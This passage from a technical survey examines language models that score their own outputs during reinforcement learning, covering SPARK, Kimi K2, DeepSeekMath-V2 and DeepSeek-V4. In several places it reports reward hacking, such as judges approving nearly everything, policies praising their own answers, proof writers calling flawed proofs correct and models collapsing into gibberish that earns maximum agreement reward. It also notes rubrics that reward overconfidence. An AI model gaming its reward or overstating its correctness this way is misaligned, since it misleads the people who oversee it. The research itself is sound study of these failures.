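Neither condition gave the judge any labeled examples during training, whereas URPO has ranking examples in every batch. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested how much such examples help in a language model. They trained Command R7B to follow detailed instructions, with the model checking its own responses against a list of requirements. Without labeled judging examples, its score on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge coming to approve almost everything. When a frozen copy of the initial model did the judging, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps.

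The shared model improved to 77.0% after 100 steps when training included labeled judging examples, examples labeled by the model's own repeated verdicts, and a penalty for approving failed responses. This supports Lu and colleagues' decision to keep preference data in the loop, though the runs had different lengths and the experiment changed several things at once. Results were higher with larger separate judges, at 82.4% with a 20-billion-parameter model and 84.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one after 200 steps. A merged model can't benefit from a larger judge without also having a larger writer, because they are the same model.

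## SPARK and a test of it on code generation

URPO trains a model to judge using preference datasets labeled by people or other models. Problems with known answers can provide practice in judging without separate preference labels, because the answer check already marks each solution right or wrong. Sareen and colleagues used such solutions to teach Yes/No verdicts. In *SPARK* (Synergistic Policy And Reward Co-Evolving Framework), Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) also use them to teach the same model to compare answers and repair wrong ones.

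### How SPARK reuses checked answers

SPARK starts with ordinary GRPO, in which a solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. It then turns the same solutions into new training examples. In some, the model judges whether a single answer is correct. In others, it chooses the better of a right and a wrong answer. In reflection examples, it sees one proposed answer and has to confirm it or, if it is wrong, work out the correct one.

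Suppose the known answer is 54 and four solutions end in 54, 54, 48 and 60. Software can turn them into four single-answer examples, two labeled "Yes" and two labeled "No". Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives up to four comparisons, and the two wrong answers give two repair tasks. None of this requires a human label or a stronger model. The examples also match the mistakes the policy currently makes, so the judging practice stays current as the policy changes.

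An example can show only the final answer or the full reasoning. Liu's team averaged 56.9 on math tests with either kind alone and 58.8 with both.

### Self-judgment at test time

After training, the model can check its own work. It answers a question, then judges the answer in reply to a second prompt. If the verdict is "No", the model criticizes its reasoning and writes a new solution in reply to a third prompt. It repeats this until it accepts an answer.

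Whether this helps depends on the verdicts. As in the formula for the generation–verification gap, p is the share of first answers that are right, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong answers that the model accepts. If a share q of the revised answers is right, then after one round of revision,

accuracy = a·p + q · [1 − a·p − b·(1 − p)]

With p = 0.5, q = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, accuracy rises from 50% to 52%. If the model judges at random (a = b = 0.5), accuracy falls to 40%, because the model discards half of its right answers and usually replaces them with wrong ones.

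Liu and colleagues saw a drop of about this size in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from, which reads images as well as text. Before they trained it, the loop lowered its math average from 49.1 to 39.9 and its score on one test, WeMath, from 62.1 to 24.1. After ordinary GRPO training on math problems, the loop raised the average slightly, from 55.2 to 56.6.

### What each kind of training contributed

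The main ablation compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to solve problems, judge answers, or do both. The math average covers seven image-based tests of math and logic. The reward average covers two test sets for reward models, RewardBench 2 and VL-RewardBench, and counts the math portion of each twice.

| Training | Math average | Reward-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
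| Solving only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Solving and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Full SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Judging practice alone raised the math average by 4.6 points, three-quarters of the gain from solving practice. Solving practice alone raised the reward average by 8.0 points, but 6.7 of those came from the math portion of VL-RewardBench, where the score rose from 35.5 to 62.1. The starting score was below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the untrained model may have had trouble giving a usable verdict, and some of the gain may reflect better formatting.

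Full SPARK scored 2.3 points higher in math than the version trained on both skills. Liu's team credit this to the repair examples and to drawing the judging examples from the current policy. However, the full SPARK score appears to include self-judgment at test time, because the same 58.8 appears in their comparison of models that use it. If so, the fairer baseline is the solving-only model with self-judgment, which scored 56.6. This cuts SPARK's lead over the solving-only model from 3.6 points to 2.2. The paper gives no SPARK score without self-judgment.

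The two skills did not always help each other in the other models:

| Starting model | Training | Math average | Reward-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, text only | None | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| | Solving only | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| | Judging only | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| | Solving and judging | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| | Full SPARK | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| | Solving and judging | 63.4 | 55.9 |
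| | Full SPARK | 65.0 | 61.0 |

Practice at judging made the text-only model a worse judge, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In the 32-billion-parameter model, training on both skills improved math but lowered the reward average. Only the full method clearly improved both averages in all three models. In the text-only model, its math average was 3.4 points higher than that of the version trained on both skills, but part of this lead is fragile because 2.1 of those points come from five more correct answers on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

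The 7-billion-parameter vision model practiced judging only on math, yet its overall score on VL-RewardBench rose from 47.7 to 62.7. Its score on the math portion of RewardBench 2, where the practice should have been most relevant, rose only from 38.8 to 39.2.

### Does better judging improve the policy's gradients?

The reward for solving problems comes from the answer check throughout training. If the known answer is 54, a solution that ends in 54 gets a reward of 1 whether the model would judge it right or wrong. The model's verdicts don't enter the advantage formula, so more accurate verdicts can't make the advantages more accurate. This conflicts with the feedback loop Liu and colleagues describe, in which "improved reward accuracy yields better policy gradients" and the better policy then produces better examples for the judge.

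This separation keeps SPARK's policy from raising its reward by judging more leniently, at least on problems with a reliable answer check. The self-checking model that Dash and colleagues trained lacks this protection.

Practice at judging can still help the model solve problems indirectly, because it changes the weights that also write solutions. The repair examples also give the model direct practice in writing correct solutions. In the SPARK experiments, training on both solving and judging scored higher than training on solving alone, by 1.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter vision model and 1.4 for the text-only model. This is evidence for an indirect effect, but the gains are small, and extra training of any kind might have produced some of them. A control run with shuffled "Yes" and "No" labels would show how much of the gain depends on learning to judge correctly.

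*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* provides stronger evidence. It compares Qwen2.5 models trained for 1,000 steps only to solve math problems with models trained for 1,000 steps only to judge their own solutions. The two groups solved about as many problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, the judging-only model averaged 21.7% and the solving-only model 20.2%. With 7 billion, the judging-only model averaged 38.4% and the solving-only model 38.9%, but the judging-only model used about a quarter as many tokens per problem.

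The effect of combining solving and judging practice depended on the schedule. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell to 37.2% when it practiced both in every step, but rose to 40.3% when it alternated between phases of solving and phases of judging. Learning to judge can therefore improve a policy even when its reward never depends on its own verdicts. The improvement comes through shared weights, which also means that training on one task can interfere with the other.

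### Moving the method to code

Code looks like a good fit for SPARK because running a program shows whether it works and often why it fails. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

They froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of add-on weights like those in Hydra-RLHF. The technique, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W:

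output = W·x + B·A·x

Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they have about 66,000 weights, 1.6% as many as W. Batjargal and Tomuro's adapter had 29.9 million weights, just under 1% of the model's total. They trained this one adapter on writing, comparing and repairing programs.

The training set had 311 short Python problems from a collection called MBPP. In each iteration, the model wrote between four and eight programs per problem, and GRPO rewarded each program for the share of unit tests it passed, minus a penalty for errors such as crashes. A second phase then trained the adapter on examples made from the same programs, with the loss

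L_extra = 0.02 × (0.05 · L_compare + 1.00 · L_repair)

For repair, the model was given a failing program with its error message and learned to write a correct one. The target was a passing program from the same batch or, if there was none, the reference solution from MBPP. Batjargal and Tomuro left out single-answer judging because one-word replies such as "Correct" differ so much from full programs.

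They compared this with GRPO alone, evaluating both on 100 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that pass all of a problem's tests.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO alone, iteration 5 | With extra phase, iteration 5 | With extra phase, iteration 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
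| Held-out MBPP pass@1 | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| Pass rate on training problems | – | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| KL divergence from original model | – | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |
| Average tokens per trained solution | – | about 180 | 95 | 86 |

With the extra phase, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% in the first iteration to 69.6% in the sixth, while the HumanEval score fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. The model got better at the problems it practiced but not at new ones. GRPO alone had a higher training pass rate at iteration 5, so the extra examples had not sped up learning on the training problems either.

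With GRPO alone, the HumanEval score peaked at 81.6% in iteration 4 and fell back to its starting value in iteration 5. At that point the two methods differed by about four of the 164 problems, which Batjargal and Tomuro consider too few to claim statistical significance.

The difference in KL divergence is much clearer. At iteration 5, the divergence from the original model was about 34 times as large with the extra phase, even though that run used a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.03 instead of 0.02). The penalty is part of the GRPO phase, and the formula for the extra loss has no such term. The divergence was only 0.0003 after the first iteration, so the drift built up later.

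Shorter trials suggest that developers can slow this drift. After three iterations on 200 problems, a version with an extra-loss weight of 0.10 had a KL divergence of 0.0941 and scored 77.3% on HumanEval. Cutting the weight to 0.03 and doubling the KL coefficient reduced the divergence to 0.0136 and raised the score to 80.0%. The model still drifted in the main experiment, which used even more cautious settings but ran for longer and on more problems.

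### What the code experiment tested

Batjargal and Tomuro argue that the drift is inherent in training one adapter on such different tasks. The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiment has no run with separate adapters, so it can't show that sharing an adapter caused the drift. The extra phase also added optimizer steps, and no baseline had the same number. All results come from one random seed and one small model.

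The experiment is also a weak test of merging a policy with a judge. Single-answer judging had no weight, and comparisons had an overall weight of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, one-twentieth of the weight on repairs. Batjargal and Tomuro did not measure how accurately the model compared programs. The run mainly tested GRPO with added supervised practice in repairing code.

That practice did not improve repair. Before training, the model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs, and after six iterations it fixed 3 of 36. Some of the targets were reference solutions, which may have little in common with the failed program or with how the model usually writes. The model can learn to reproduce them without learning to find and correct a mistake.

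The repair targets could also explain why the programs got shorter. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the extra phase pulled the model toward its short targets, including the single-letter answers to comparisons. Since those answers had so little weight, the reference solutions, which are often a few lines of bare code, are the more likely cause. A shorter program isn't necessarily worse, but the change shows that the extra phase altered how the model wrote.

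The result does show a risk that a rule-based reward can't remove, which is that training on a secondary task can substantially change a model's writing through weights that both tasks share. This happened even though the unit tests tied the reward to whether the programs worked and the model couldn't approve its own mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether a better mix of judging and repair would have the same effect, or whether larger models are less susceptible.

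### Other tests of sharing and separation

A closer replication of SPARK gave a small positive result. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B with rule-based rewards for both final answers and intermediate steps. They then reused its solutions as single-answer and comparison examples. Leaving these examples out lowered the average score on four tests from 64.4 to 63.5. Almost all of the difference came from two tests of broad college-level knowledge, while scores on the two visual math tests changed by 0.2 points or less. Each score comes from a single checkpoint, so a difference this small could be chance.

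*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) reports a better result on code with a different kind of judging. Its system, CoVer, uses GRPO to train one model to write both programs and unit tests for them. Each program's reward is the share of trusted tests it passes. A test written by the model earns a reward if its results help distinguish better programs from worse ones.

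Suppose two programs pass six of seven trusted tests and two others pass two of seven. If the better pair passes a new test and the worse pair fails it, the test's reward is the mutual information between its results and program quality, log 2 = 0.69. A test that all four pass has a mutual information of zero. A test that only the worse pair passes also has a mutual information of 0.69, but CoVer gives it no reward because passing it indicates a worse program.

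After 350 steps, CoVer's 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 35.9% of problems across five coding benchmarks. The same model trained only to write programs solved 33.5%, and the untrained model solved 30.2%. A second full training run differed by 0.6 points, so the 2.4-point gain is probably real. However, each of CoVer's steps included an additional update for the tests.

Most of the gain depended on how the system rewarded the tests. When a test earned full reward only because every correct program passed it, the average was 33.9%, barely above training on programs alone. CoVer shows that one set of weights can learn to write code and check it without its code getting worse. Its model checks code by writing tests that a computer can run, whereas SPARK's gives a verdict.

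The most direct comparison of shared and separate adapters comes from work on image captions. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to check whether a caption matches an image. The model has three roles, which are to insert a small error into a correct caption, judge the caption, and repair it. Its average score on four groups of tests was 83.2 before training and 86.9 after training with all weights shared. The average was 86.4 when each role had its own adapter on a shared backbone, and 85.1 when the judge was frozen.

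Separate adapters therefore did not help there, though the difference is small. The tests measured how well the model judged captions but not whether its writing got worse, which was the problem in the code experiment. The three roles also involve captions of similar length, so they may interfere with each other less than writing programs and giving one-letter verdicts would.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) describes a stricter separation. Its generator is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text a block at a time. The generator's network stays frozen, and the verifier has its own adapter and a small scoring head, together about 1% of that network's size. After each block, the verifier scores the text so far. If the score is too low, the generator writes four alternatives and the software keeps the best-scoring version.

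Training this verifier can neither cause drift in the generator nor improve its weights, the same trade-off as with a stop-gradient. Batjargal and Tomuro propose separate adapters for code as the most promising next step, and know of no earlier work that has tried them. If the shared base stayed frozen, separate adapters would protect the generator from the extra phase, but would give up the indirect benefit that practice at judging seems to have had in mathematics.

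## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4: self-scoring in large released models

The experiments with URPO, SPARK and similar methods mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, have used related methods on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, which anyone can download. Their technical reports contain only a few paragraphs on scoring. DeepSeek has given more detail about a related system that writes and checks mathematical proofs.

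### Kimi K2 ranks its own responses

Moonshot's Kimi Team released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and described it in *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards for mathematics, logic and code. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 supplied the reward by comparing its own responses, a method the team calls self-critique rubric reward.

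K2 first learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. In reinforcement learning, it was both the actor and the critic. It wrote several responses to a prompt, then compared them in pairs and ranked them, using three sets of rubrics.

The core rubrics describe a good assistant as one that answers clearly without unnecessary detail, converses naturally in a suitable tone, and focuses on the substance of the request, without flattery or remarks about the question itself. The prescriptive rubrics forbid opening a response with a compliment such as "Good question!" or having the response explain why it is good or how well it met the request. Otherwise, the policy could learn to win the critic's comparisons by praising its own answers. Human annotators wrote the remaining rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The team can make some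 rubrics mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own judgment.

The rewards enter a squared loss:

loss = [r(x, y) − r̄ − τ · log (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))]²

Here r̄ is the average reward across responses to the same prompt, π_old is the policy that generated them, and τ limits the size of the update. The loss is zero when the log ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ, so training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

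The Kimi Team don't specify how they turn a ranking into r. They could simply use the share of comparisons that each response wins. If four responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their three comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.5. With τ = 1, the loss pushes the best response toward 1.65 times its previous probability and the worst toward 0.61 times. The average is 0.5 for any group, so a lenient critic can't inflate the rewards. But four nearly equal responses would get the same rewards as four very different ones, a problem that GRPO also has when it divides by the standard deviation. Comparing every pair also takes much more compute as groups grow, because four responses need six comparisons and 16 need 120.

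### How checkable tasks update the critic

While K2 trains on problems with verifiable rewards, the Kimi Team use its attempts to keep updating the critic. SPARK uses the same kind of data to train its model to judge, although the Kimi Team don't describe the format of their examples. They expect this training to improve the critic's judgment of responses that no program can check. SPARK's results give mixed support for this. Training on math judgments improved a vision model's scores on other kinds of comparison but made a text-only model a worse judge.

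It is also unclear whether the actor and critic share weights. The team describe both as K2 and write that the model judges its own outputs, but they also refer to a "critic model" that they refine during training. The critic could be the same model with a different prompt, or a copy of K2 with its own updates.

Some of the scores used to train K2 came from other systems. The team trained a separate judge to find sentences that make factual claims the context doesn't support, and used it as a reward model for faithfulness. For instructions with several constraints, code checked properties such as length, and a language model judged the rest. An additional check looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

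### Overconfidence, and how K2 performed

The Kimi Team acknowledge that their rubrics may favor responses that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. They attribute this to rules that discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to core rubrics that reward a single, definite answer when a user asks for a recommendation. K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. The team suggest that later rubrics could handle uncertainty more carefully, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

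Neither of the two listed prescriptive rules mentions hedging. The list may omit a rule, or the critic may have treated a disclaimer as another kind of comment on the response. In the second case, a rule against one trick would also have discouraged honest caution.

K2 did well on open-ended tasks at the time. It won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, where the next best model in the report, Gemini 2.5 Flash, won 72.8%. A language model judges that benchmark and may favor confident answers, as the critic does. However, K2 also did well on LMSYS Arena, where human users vote between anonymous responses. On July 17, 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, it ranked first among open models and fifth overall.

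The comparison models differ from K2 in size, data and almost everything else, so these results don't isolate the effect of self-critique. The report doesn't include results for a version of K2 trained with a separate judge.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof writer that learns from a proof checker

Checking the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because a proof may have no numerical answer and can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to find the flaws in them.

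They started with the checker. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The checker learned by GRPO to write an analysis and then a score s′, with a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' score. The reward was zero if the checker didn't follow the required format.

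A checker can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing errors. Shao's team therefore had mathematicians rate the checker's analyses and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the same model's ratings were used in the reward, part of the rise may come from the checker learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

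The proof writer initially earned only the checker's score. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Now s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's analysis. The table gives the reward when the format is correct and m is 1:

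| Checker's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The proof-writing model gets some reward for correctly rating its own proof as worthless, but it gets more for a better proof, so it gains most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes. Its self-assigned score affects only the smaller term of the total reward, and rating a bad proof as good lowers that total. The reward for the proof itself never comes from this score.

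#### When the writer and checker share weights

The writer and the checker share weights only at certain points. In each round, Shao and colleagues train the checker first, then start the writer from the checker's weights and train it separately on the checker's scores. Before the next round, they combine both skills in one model by fine-tuning it on selected outputs, and the next checker starts from that model. The writer therefore has a separate checker while it learns, much as Ziegler's team recommended in 2019.

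The writer was overconfident early on even though it started from the weights of a trained checker. Training only on proofs may have weakened its judgment, or it may be harder for a model to assess a proof it has just written in the same response. Shao's team don't distinguish between these explanations.

To keep up with the writer, the checker needs labels for new and harder proofs. The team get them by running the checker many times on each proof and having the model verify any errors it reports. If the model confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, their score becomes the label. If it confirms none of the reported errors, the proof gets a 1. The team discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

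Repeated analyses are more likely to find a flaw than a single check. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%. Repetition doesn't help with flaws the model can't detect. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

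#### Results on competition problems

For the hardest tests, the final proof writer did both jobs. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analyzed each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the proofs with the highest scores:

| Competition | Share of points | Problems fully solved |
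|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 83.3% | 5 of 6 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Putnam 2024 | 98.3% | 11 of 12 |

The first two results were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. The fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Because people assigned the grades, these results are good evidence that one network can both write proofs and judge them. In some of the paper's other tests, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, DeepSeek's own checker graded the proofs. This may have favored DeepSeek's model, which was trained to get high scores from that checker.

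### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own reward model

DeepSeek merged the two roles more fully in its next main model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. Rules and test cases provide the rewards for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, a generative reward model guided by rubrics scores the responses. It replaces DeepSeek's scalar reward models, which need many human labels.

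According to the DeepSeek-V4 report, "the actor network natively functions as the GRM" (generative reward model). DeepSeek trains this network with reinforcement learning on judging as well as writing, so it improves at both. This is close to URPO's design. URPO's developers published their data mix, ranking reward and schedule, but DeepSeek's account of the reward model has no equivalent details.

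DeepSeek's researchers argue that the judge benefits from the model's reasoning ability, which makes its scores robust, and that the method performs better with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. They don't report the number of annotations, the judge's accuracy or results from a run with a separate reward model. A method that needs fewer labels could be worthwhile even if its scores were only as good as a scalar reward model's, but the researchers don't compare the two on labels or scores.

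#### Does the released model inherit the judge?

The network that people download did not go through this training directly. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, and for different levels of reasoning effort. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. The company then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student, a step that replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. The student learns by minimising

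Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. The student writes a response, a relevant specialist computes its own probabilities for every possible token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward those.

This could transfer judging ability very well. Suppose that when scoring a response, a specialist gives a probability of 0.9 to a score of 4 and 0.1 to a score of 3, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.51, and reducing it trains the student to match the specialist's probability for each score, not just its most likely score.

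But the student learns this only if the training prompts include judging tasks, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether they do. Without such prompts, the student would have to rely on whatever judging ability it already had or picked up indirectly from other tasks. Testing the student and the specialists on the same set of ranked responses would show how much of the specialists' judging ability the student has.

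Distillation transfers the specialists' writing habits to the released model, including any they scored too highly. But the released model doesn't train on its own scores in this final stage, so it can't reinforce those habits by scoring them highly itself.

### Side tasks on stored computation

DeepSeek-V4 also includes a working example of how merging can improve efficiency. Before answering, a chatbot may need to classify the subject of a request, write search queries, or decide whether to search the web. Developers often give these jobs to a separate small model, which has to process the whole conversation again.

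DeepSeek instead adds a special token for each job to the end of the text, and the main model does the job using its existing cache. One token makes the model decide whether a prompt needs a web search, another makes it judge how authoritative the sources should be, and a third, placed after the first response, makes it write a title for the conversation. Some of the jobs can run in parallel. DeepSeek reports that the method significantly shortens the wait for the first word of an answer and saves its engineers from maintaining a second model, but gives no timings.

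The token for source quality makes the model do a small classification task, much like a judge prompt placed after a response. But none of the listed tokens is used to score a response, and the training rewards come from the generative reward model.

### Later models from Moonshot

Moonshot has extended its use of generative reward models, although it is less clear whether the policy still judges itself. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents these models as a continuation of K2's self-critique. They now score coding agents, search agents and systems that produce documents or other artifacts, as well as chat, and they supplement verifiable rewards where those exist. The criteria include helpfulness, appropriate level of detail and visual quality. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to make the rewards harder to exploit.

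The report doesn't identify the network behind these judges. For synthetic visual puzzles, the verifier was the older Kimi K2, a separate model from the policy. The two are still closely related, because K2.5's training continued from a late K2 checkpoint.

The abstract of *Kimi K3* (July 2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but not how the model's responses were scored. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. If the teachers scored their own responses, it is unclear whether the released K3 inherited their ability to judge, as is also the case with DeepSeek-V4.

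### Would a separate judge have done better?

These reports show that developers can train very large models with self-scoring, or something close to it, without ruining the result. They don't show that self-scoring beats a separate scorer, because none of them compares the two in otherwise matched runs. A strong final model's quality could come from pretraining, verifiable rewards or data, and a separate scorer might have made the model even better.

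Experiments on smaller models suggest that a separate judge can have an advantage over a merged one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on policies with 0.6 to 8 billion, and found that a larger judge kept helping even when it was already bigger than the policy. A merged model can't benefit in this way, because its judge and policy are the same model. The study also found that judges that answered directly usually sustained better policies than judges that reasoned first, which counts somewhat against DeepSeek's argument that reasoning makes scoring robust. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and all of them were much smaller than DeepSeek-V4.

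A company may lose little by having its largest model score itself, because it may not have a bigger model to use as a judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does have a bigger counterpart, the Pro version, with more than five times as many parameters. To test whether self-scoring is worth using when a stronger judge is available, DeepSeek could train one Flash specialist on its own scores and another on scores from a Pro specialist, then have people compare their responses.

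## Errors shared by writer and judge, and designs that keep part of the scorer separate

The main objection to self-scoring is that writing and judging draw on the same knowledge. An error in that knowledge can lead a model both to write a wrong answer and to approve it. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are wrong. If a judge misses 30% of these errors, 6% of all responses are wrong but approved. A judge that shares the writer's blind spots might miss 75% of them, raising the figure to 15%.

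In GRPO, a wrong response that the judge misses gets the same advantage as a right one. Suppose a group has two right responses and two wrong ones, and the judge catches only one of the wrong ones. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the fourth. The update then makes the missed error more likely, along with the right answers.

This problem may not show up in ordinary tests of judging. Both judges in the example might miss 30% of the errors in a benchmark made from other models' responses, and differ only when they judge this writer's mistakes.

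### Does a model favor its own responses?

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study self-preference, the tendency of language models to favor their own responses when they act as judges. Early studies mostly used open-ended tasks such as summarization, where a strong model may prefer its own response because that response is better. Later work controls for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias as the score a judge gives its own response minus a reference score, which stands in for the response's real quality.

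*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, factual questions and programming tasks, all with answers that software can check. Eleven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models and saw every pair in both orders.

When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. In pairs of answers to MATH500 problems where exactly one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU. More accurate models tended to make fewer mistakes, but to prefer their own answers more often when they were wrong.

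A judge can produce this result without recognizing its own writing. If it solves the problem again and repeats its mistake, it would prefer the same wrong answer from any model. In self-scoring, a repeated mistake is worse than a preference for the model's own style because it can put a wrong response above a right one. A style preference would raise every score in a GRPO group equally and cancel out.

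The 86% may still overstate the danger within a GRPO group, where the right answer also comes from the model, so the model can solve the problem at least some of the time. Chen's team also found that judges favored their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But explanations often made scores less accurate in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit may depend on the judge being able to work out the answer.

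### Collapse when agreement is the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model trains on its own scores for a long time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each math problem, and software treated the most common final answer as correct, so the reward needed no judge prompt. Solutions with that answer got a reward of 1 and the others got 0.

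Suppose a model answers 7 in half of its attempts and 9, the right answer, in 30%. A vote among the attempts rewards 7. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's top answer toward 1. Accuracy on this problem would therefore fall from 30% toward zero. If 9 had been the most common answer, accuracy would have risen toward 100%.

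Taking more votes doesn't correct errors that the writer and judge share, because a larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably even when that answer is wrong. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on majority votes for questions about people's intentions, emotions, humor and preferences. With 16 responses per question instead of four, small gains on intentions and humor became losses, and the loss on preferences grew from 8 points to 26. Only the emotion task improved.

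Shafayat's team trained on three problem sets and tested on three separate sets of competition problems. On two of the training sets, training with voting reached about the same peak accuracy as reinforcement learning with known answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. That peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training with known answers eventually reached.

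As accuracy fell, the model's reward and its KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply. The model had started writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. Longer training on the easier MATH problems also ended in collapse.

The team tried three remedies. The first was to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak in accuracy. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so 1% of DAPO was enough to find it. The second was to take all the votes from the original model before training began, which kept training stable, with accuracy comparable to that from updated votes. The last was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. This prevented collapse through three passes over the data and did about as well as training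 on the full set with known answers. It needs no answer key, because the size of the majority was enough to identify easy problems.

None of these methods corrects a wrong majority answer. Stopping early limits how much the model learns from it, fixed votes prevent new wrong majorities, and easy problems produce fewer of them. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when training without labels works. The paper examines whether the errors of two reward sources have a common component across a whole batch. This matters because unrelated errors partly cancel when training averages over a batch, while errors in a common direction add up.

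### Separate weights are no cure

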